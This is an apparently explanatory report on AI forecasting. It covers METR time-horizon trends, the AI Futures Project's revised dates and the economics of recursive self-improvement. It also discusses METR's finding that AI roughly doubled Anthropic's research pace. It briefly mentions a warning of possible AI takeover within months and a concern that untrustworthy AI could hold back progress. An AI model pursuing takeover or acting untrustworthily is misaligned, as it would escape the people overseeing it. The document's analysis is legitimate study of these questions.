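If the acceleration continued without end, the doublings that begin at 4 months would add up to 40 months, and the horizon would become infinite before a steady trend had reached one working year. The AI Futures Project argues that something like this has to happen eventually if an AI ever outperforms people on tasks of every length, because such a system would have no finite horizon. Past data don't show when that would happen. METR tested the idea on models released up to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted them much better than a curve heading for infinity.

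The doubling time depends on which past models a forecaster counts. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Going from 1.5 hours to a working year would take about six years at the long-run rate and a little under four at the 2025 rate.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated an even shorter doubling time of 3.5 months from the latest models but expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. In this form of training, a model tries tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. Companies could multiply the amount cheaply while it took up a small share of their computing budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share. The essay also said the pace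 could instead increase if AI became useful enough to speed up AI companies' own research.

AI time horizons may also be shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs inside the two companies. At 80 per cent success, the horizon on real work was 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than benchmark results for the same models would suggest. Closing either gap would take a little over five doublings, so if the target horizon must be reached on real work, the constant-doubling dates in the table move back by 20 to 30 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

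One weakness in Naam's comparison is that the benchmark figures are themselves extrapolations, in a range that METR's older tasks could barely measure. A target as long as a working year may also already account for part of the gap, since few programmers ever do a single task that long. But that is a guess, and nobody has worked out which horizon on METR's tidy tasks corresponds to replacing a company's engineers. The AI Futures Project concedes that perhaps no finite horizon does.

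### How one team's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts and its reasons for changing them, so readers can see which of these choices moved its dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the arrival of superintelligence in 2027 because they thought that was the most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were later. For example, if someone gives 10 per cent to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent to 2029 and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2029.

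Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the AI 2027 scenario. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post that accompanied the scenario, put other members' medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so even the team thought slower progress was more likely.

In December 2025 the team released the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model. At median settings, the date moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of the change came from rethinking how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, and less came from events since the previous model.

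The new model starts with METR's trend, then bends it upwards as AI starts to help with research and downwards as growth in chips, investment and staff slows. After the Automated Coder arrives, faster coding matters less and less, because limited compute restricts how many experiments can be run. Progress then depends mainly on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecaster enters a range for each uncertain input, and the computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, which gives a spread of dates.

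The forecasters then adjusted the model's output using their own judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for an Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. A correction like this had helped before, when the older model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and Lifland chose 2030. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that the milestone was at most five years away, but mostly deferred to the model's later dates.

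Four months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised test showed faster growth, and new models had kept up the quick pace that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

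Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80 per cent horizon from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. In the table of doublings, this change and the shorter doubling time together move the constant-trend date from October 2031 to October 2029. The shorter doubling time, which is supported by measurements, accounts for most of the shift. The lower horizon accounts for six to nine months and is based on one person's impression of one model. Kokotajlo's actual median was earlier than October 2029 because the AI Futures Model allows the trend to accelerate.

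By August the team had found a measure it preferred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing, so the team subtracted 1 and assumed the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

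The team prefers this method mainly because it is less sensitive to the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, delays the date by less than four months. But the method is very sensitive to the starting value. METR had found an uplift of at most 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, starting at 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting at 4 gives September 2027.

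Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that uplift, time horizon and revenue all gave similar dates. But all three relied on Kokotajlo's own guesses, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the team may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. The other two forecasters used the same model and reached quite different conclusions.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
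|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three thought an Automated Coder might arrive in 2027. They differed mainly over how long it could take if the trends proved misleading, and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates of this were forty years apart. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered its estimated chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 per cent to 60, partly because untrustworthy or misguided AI might hold back coding even as technical skill improved.

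In the August update, the team also decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who expects regulation to delay AI by three years could accept the whole analysis and still publish a later date. The updated model also accounts for the time it takes to train a new system whenever researchers improve an algorithm. The earlier version left this out, which made very fast takeoffs look more likely than they should have.

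The largest revision came in November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Until then, Kokotajlo's 50 per cent date for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been just before 2029. Now all the authors expected one during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development.

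The team estimated new dates with several quick extrapolations. Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how the team handled uncertainty in the inputs. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and its employees' reports of how much AI boosted their own work gave mid-2028. The team also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the team also required a modest 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

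Keeping only the runs that match the news is a reasonable quick fix, but it can only select among futures the model already produced. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure is wrong, the remaining runs have the same flaw. The team looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The quick extrapolations aren't independent of one another, since much of their evidence comes from Anthropic. METR also said it would not be surprised by a true rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end of that range the speed-up would be much less surprising.

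The case for 2027 doesn't depend entirely on runaway feedback, however. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste reaches the milestone by the end of that year even though it assumes that progress won't accelerate further. A sceptic would have to argue that METR's estimate is too high, that research taste is the wrong measure, or that progress will slow from its recent pace.

### Forecasts in late 2026

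Mowshowitz thought that the team had moved in the right direction but a little too far, and that companies' statements had justified much of the change months before METR's estimate. This is a real disagreement, because both forecasts concern a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Most other published forecasts concern different events. Paul Christiano, for example, warned in November of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, which can't be read as a median date for any level of ability.

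Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Two older group forecasts, one from prediction platforms and one from AI researchers, show how far these individuals' views are from wider opinion, although both were made before the events of 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Exact milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
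| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, depending on the author |
| Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50 per cent in 2027; surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |
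| Dwarkesh Patel (reported by Mowshowitz) | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, combined (reported by the AI Futures Project) | December 2025 | AGI, by the platforms' own definitions | 50 per cent chance by 2030 |
| AI researchers (reported by Sarma and colleagues) | 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent chance by 2047 |
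| AI researchers (reported by Sarma and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent chance by 2116 |

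## Could AI that improves AI cause a runaway?

Once a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, recursive self-improvement could keep accelerating or taper off. Which of these happens depends largely on two quantities that economists use to describe research, and nobody has measured either well.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has four premises and a conclusion:

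1. People will build an AI that does AI research at least as well as the best human researchers.
2. That AI will be able to build a better AI researcher than itself, and so will each of its successors.
3. Each round of improvement will help enough for the next round to come faster.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, will stop the process early.
5. Therefore AI will leave human ability far behind, and will do so quickly.

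An explosion also requires the third premise, though Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow from the second. An AI could build a better successor every time, but if each gain were half as large as the one before, the total improvement would never reach twice the first gain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called this issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its improved ability to improve itself again.

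### The argument as an equation

Recent attempts to answer this borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units,

rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

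The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort pays. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises it by only 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

percentage growth rate of A = A^(−β) × E^λ

If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort. A company with a fixed staff would therefore make slower and slower progress, and would have to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace.

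AI researchers change this because companies can copy them. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E equals A times some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives

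percentage growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The outcome now depends on how λ compares with β. If λ is larger, the growth rate keeps rising as the software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

The equation also gives the pace. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes q times as long as the last, where q = 1 / 2^(λ−β). If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

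D + Dq + Dq² + Dq³ + … = D / (1 − q)

When λ exceeds β, q is less than 1 and this sum is finite, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the moment when all the doublings would be complete a singularity.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this is a model of an explosion in efficiency. It adds more researchers of the same quality and ignores the possibility that they also become cleverer. That makes it something of a lower bound on what could happen, though it leaves out obstacles too.

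### Small errors, large differences

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 40 months | 41 months |
| 0.1 | 0.93 times | 90 months | 179 months |
| 0 | the same | 120 months | never |
| −0.1 | 1.07 times | 167 months | never |
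| −1 | 2 times | 1,023 years | never |

If λ is 1.4, a forecaster who puts β at 0.9 will predict a singularity in 41 months. With β at 1.3, the forecast moves to 179 months, more than eleven years later, and with β at 1.5, the forecaster will predict no singularity. Researchers can't yet measure β anywhere near accurately enough to choose among these values.

It would also be hard to tell a runaway from a slowdown early on, even after software had become eight times as good. Those first three doublings take about 34 months if λ−β is 0.1 and about 39 months if it is −0.1.

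A real system would never reach infinity. Ord lists several limits that could stop it, including the best possible design for a silicon chip, the best possible neural network, a lack of data on some subjects, and flaws in the AI that started the process. An explosion could therefore end well below the limits of intelligence itself. Such a ceiling would limit how powerful the AI became but would have little effect on the date. In the top row of the table, all the progress beyond 1,000-fold happens in the last six weeks, so a ceiling at 1,000-fold would barely change the forecast.

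### Estimates of λ and β

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio can be estimated from historical data. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate for years, the extra difficulty of finding ideas must have cancelled out the growth in research effort. In that case λ divided by β, usually written r, equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software doubles twice in the time it takes effort to double once, r is 2, which is above the threshold of 1 that a runaway requires.

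GovAI's paper uses central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 0.76 times as long as the last, so if the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months. By then progress is roughly ten times as fast as today. Dong Jing (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the paper draws on historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9.

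The uncertainty is much wider than the central figures suggest. One estimate in the paper gives a 90 per cent probability that r is between 0.73 and 2.09. If the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 1.01, the singularity would arrive in 22 months at the top of that range, while at the bottom each doubling would take 21 per cent longer than the one before.

The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. Jones's theory assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, but a λ of 1.40 implies that twice the effort would bring 2.6 times the progress. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, β would be 0.72, and a first doubling of 12 months would lead to a singularity in 68 months instead of 51. Nathan Lambert, who studies language models, expects AI labour to fall well short of even a λ of 1. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding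 more agents to a problem brings more friction and repetition, and he expects that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential in hindsight.

The data behind these estimates are rough. For example, some analysts have measured research effort on language models by counting published papers on language processing. That count leaves out the work in other branches of AI that language models later benefited from.

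### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has used the equation to make forecasts. In Davidson's 2023 model, superintelligence arrives one to twelve months after AGI, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold. Later work focused on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data cause a runaway while the stock of chips stays the same.

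Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They define a year of progress as the gains from both software and chips in a recent year. Progress would be faster still if companies also added chips during the explosion.

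These forecasts depend on how much full automation would speed up research at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits. A reader commenting on Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that it gave no argument for putting the limit of learning efficiency four to ten years of recent progress above the human brain, and that half the inputs to one central estimate were guesses from five employees of AI laboratories. The range for the limit matters especially because an explosion cannot compress ten years of progress into a shorter time if only six years' worth remain. The paper's percentages are best read as a careful summary of what Davidson and Houlden believe.

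### Experiments need chips

AI systems that do AI research still have to test their ideas by training models and comparing the results, which takes compute. A company can copy these systems far more easily than it can build a data centre. If a million copies share the chips that a thousand people used before, they may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate how this changes r. In their figures from AI laboratories, the growth rates of software, compute and research staff are in the ratio 1.1 to 1.3 to 0.85. Dividing software growth by staff growth alone gives an r of about 1.3, enough for a runaway. But if compute counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, r falls to about 0.96. And since AI would multiply only the staff, the returns relevant to a runaway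 are about a third of that, or 0.32.

In symbols, research effort becomes

E = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

Doubling AI labour without adding chips then raises effort by only 26 per cent. With GovAI's estimates of λ and β, λ−β changes from 0.39 to −0.54, and each doubling takes 1.46 times as long as the last. The same estimates therefore produce either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how one counts the chips.

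The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, observes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continued, a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of both. In the extreme case, doubling A would double the number of experiments the chips could run, so the compute term would grow as fast as the labour term and the objection would disappear.

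A runaway could happen with less than this. With GovAI's values, it is enough if each doubling of A lets the same chips run about 50 per cent more useful experiments. This is plausible for small tests of an idea, which need less compute as algorithms improve. It is less plausible if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Researchers then have to test them at close to full size, and companies tend to make their largest models as large as their chips allow. How well small experiments predict the results of large ones may therefore matter more than how clever AI researchers become. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring this, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing what they achieve.

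### Naam's estimate and the reply

The best-known recent case against a runaway is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026 by the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam. Naam (2026) calculated from current data that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for the process to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. If "stronger" refers to r, which has to reach 1, his estimate implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2, lower than the 0.32 from Ho and Whitfill's figures. With β at 1 and r at 0.2, each doubling would take 1.7 times as long as the last if only AI labour increased.

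Naam argues that keeping up the recent pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology because companies keep buying chips. He acknowledges that this forecast could be another underestimate of AI, and says the subject needs better data.

The best reply is that Naam's data comes from a period when people still did much of the research. A process that has to wait for people at several steps will look weak until AI takes over the last of them. Naam also argued that nobody could see AI research accelerating, but six weeks later METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.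 Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to produce a great deal of progress within a single year.

Naam disputes whether the acceleration compounds, and a single speed-up can't settle that. In the equation, handing more of the work to AI raises k, the amount of research effort that a given level of software provides. That speeds up progress whether or not λ exceeds β. Suppose software had been doubling every 12 months, automation cut the next doubling to 3 months, and λ−β were −0.3. The following doublings would take 3.7 months, then 4.5, then 5.6. The first seven doublings after automation would make software 128 times as good in about three and a half years, half the time they would have taken at the old pace. This would happen without any runaway, and the eighth doubling would take longer than the original 12 months.

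So METR's finding weakens Naam's claim that there is no acceleration, but not the claim that acceleration can't sustain itself. If progress kept speeding up after AI had taken over nearly all the work, while the supply of chips grew no faster than before, that would be evidence against the second claim.

### The time each generation takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice a company trains a model, puts it to work, and later uses the results to train another. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a true singularity is possible.

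Ord proves that a singularity requires both that AI's ability grows without limit over successive generations and that generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If generation times shrink that fast, quite modest improvements are enough, but otherwise no improvement per generation is large enough. For example, if every generation takes at least three months, no more than eight can fit into two years, and eight finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, even if each generation is vastly better than the last.

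Ord uses an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

Slightly slower shrinking can prevent a singularity. If each generation takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on), a singularity arrives after 24 months. If the nth generation instead takes 12 months divided by n (12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on), it never arrives, because the total time grows without limit. The two series are identical for the first 18 months. Even the slower one would fit more than 12,000 generations into its first ten years.

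Ord thinks generation times probably can't fall close to zero. An AI can rewrite the program that manages its own work in seconds, but it gains little from repeating this unless the underlying model improves too, and training a better model takes months. A new generation of chip-making machines takes decades to develop. Ord therefore expects that progress in an explosion would start at the pace people set, speed up as AI cut the generation time, settle into much faster exponential growth once the generation time could fall no further, and level off as the room for improvement ran out.

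*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a delay between improving the software and putting it to work. In its model, any fixed delay rules out a singularity, but growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay and GovAI's values of λ and β, the number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had doubled ten times would have doubled twenty times about half a year later.

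Generation times therefore weaken the argument for a singularity much more than they weaken the argument for danger. As Ord notes, a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. Safety researchers and governments would then have a tenth of the time to respond at each stage.

Whether growth is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' ratings, known as Elo scores, have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo score is a logarithm, so a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth. The choice of scale matters less to whether a singularity exists, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity at the same moment. Some measures can still mislead. An AI with an infinite time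 horizon on METR's tasks would be perfectly reliable at that kind of work but could still be poor at much else.

### How late could anyone tell?

Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one assumes a particular form for the equation. Li and colleagues assume one and ask how long an observer would need to tell steady exponential growth from a runaway, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, each multiplying A by the same factor, and they arrive faster as A rises. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and already knows how often they came at first and how strong the acceleration would be if it were real.

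The figures below use GovAI's values and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months.

| Effect of each improvement | 90 per cent range for the singularity | Improvements needed to tell | Average time until then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent better | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent better | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
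| Twice as good | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

The observer can recognise a runaway with most of the time still ahead if progress comes in many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few large ones. If each improvement doubles A, for example, the software is already 512 times as good as at the start by the time the observer can be reasonably sure, and fewer than two months remain.

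Real observers see papers, products and company statements instead of a complete list of improvements, and they don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that not knowing the starting rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60 per cent, though they have not proved this. But a real observer could also look inside the company and see directly how it does its research, a possibility the model leaves out.

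Getting closer to the singularity would not make its date easier to predict in relative terms. When each improvement doubles A, the time left is nearly always between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time, whether that is four months or four days. A government that needed 12 months to put safeguards in place, and wanted a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The calculation begins at 4.5 months, so even a government that started immediately would have less than a 95 per cent chance.

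These figures take r as known. When Li and colleagues instead drew r from a range matching the published one, the chance of a runaway was 74 per cent. In the runaway cases the median wait was 17 months, but 15 per cent took more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. They present all of this as an illustration of the mathematics, not a forecast.

They also tried moving some of the AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Keeping half of them on other work makes the wait for the singularity 2.6 times as long but does not prevent it. To turn the runaway into steady exponential growth, the share moved has to grow as the software improves, reaching about 47 per cent when A has risen tenfold and 85 per cent when it has risen a thousandfold.

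### The singularity of 13 November 2026

People have fitted a runaway curve to real data before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. It fitted estimates going back two thousand years and gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was somewhat more than eight billion.

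The formula was reasonable, because population had grown roughly as the AI equation predicts when λ exceeds β. More people had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and growth sped up. Von Foerster's curve makes population inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from 3 billion in 1960, it gives 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The actual figures were about 5.6 billion and 7 billion.

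The link between technology and the number of people broke because people had fewer children as they became richer, and the population growth rate began to fall within a decade of the paper. AI companies would have no such reason to stop copying AIs that do research, so the comparison doesn't show that an AI runaway would fail in the same way. But an AI runaway would also depend on several links, and a shortage of chips for experiments could stop it just as thoroughly.

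The total number of people stayed close to the formula's curve for more than thirty years, and in 1993 it was only about 7 per cent below it. The growth rate showed the formula's failure much more clearly. It should have reached 3 per cent a year by then, but it was about half that. Anyone who fits such a curve to AI should also check whether the growth rate is still rising, because the latest measurement can lie close to the curve long after the acceleration has stopped.

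## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Only insiders can see how fast an AI company's research is moving. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, examine its research from the inside. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. Few people now doubt that AI helps with AI research, but estimates of how much it helps differ almost tenfold.

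### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. The team worked from company records and did not try the unreleased models itself. The records included the date each model became available to most employees, so the team could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

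The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is spread across tasks, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the acceleration is smaller than it looks, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks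 less than other companies do.

The newer unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would allow that reading. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

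METR drew on more than the index. Most of its staff judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result, had roughly doubled. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

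Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

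Anthropic had made its own estimate before METR began its review. In August it published a document saying that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

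### From doubled progress to labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The speedup of researchers is called labour uplift, which is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to match what they do with it.

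Since training compute did not grow faster than before, better software had to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose software previously provided half of all progress and chips the other half. For overall progress to become twice as fast, software must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software provided two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, and settles on a factor of 2 to 3.

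Better software depends in turn on both labour and experiment compute, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

pace of software progress = labour^(1/2) × experiment compute^(1/2)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the labour uplift has to equal the square of the speed-up. Software that improves 2 times as fast needs a labour uplift of 4, and 3 times as fast needs an uplift of 9. With the weights Ho and Whitfill used, one third for labour and two thirds for compute, the uplifts would be 8 and 27.

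The final adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. At the old pace, hiring and new chips made up for this. At the new pace, Anthropic uses up the easy ideas much faster but doesn't hire much faster, so AI has to provide a growing uplift to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days' worth of thinking, reading, typing and talking done per calendar day. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

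Small changes in METR's figure greatly change the result of this calculation. The table leaves out the final adjustment, which attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and assumes that software used to provide between half and two thirds of progress.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of software progress with AI's help | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
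| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 3.2 to 3.9 | 10 to 15 |

So the argument that labour uplift must be well above the overall speed-up is sound, but METR's benchmark data are compatible with an uplift of either 3 or 15.

### What researchers report about themselves

Cotra's figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees say. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they used emoji reactions to show how much the best internal model sped them up. Brinsa reports that the average answer in October was about 12 times, though METR called the polls very loose evidence.

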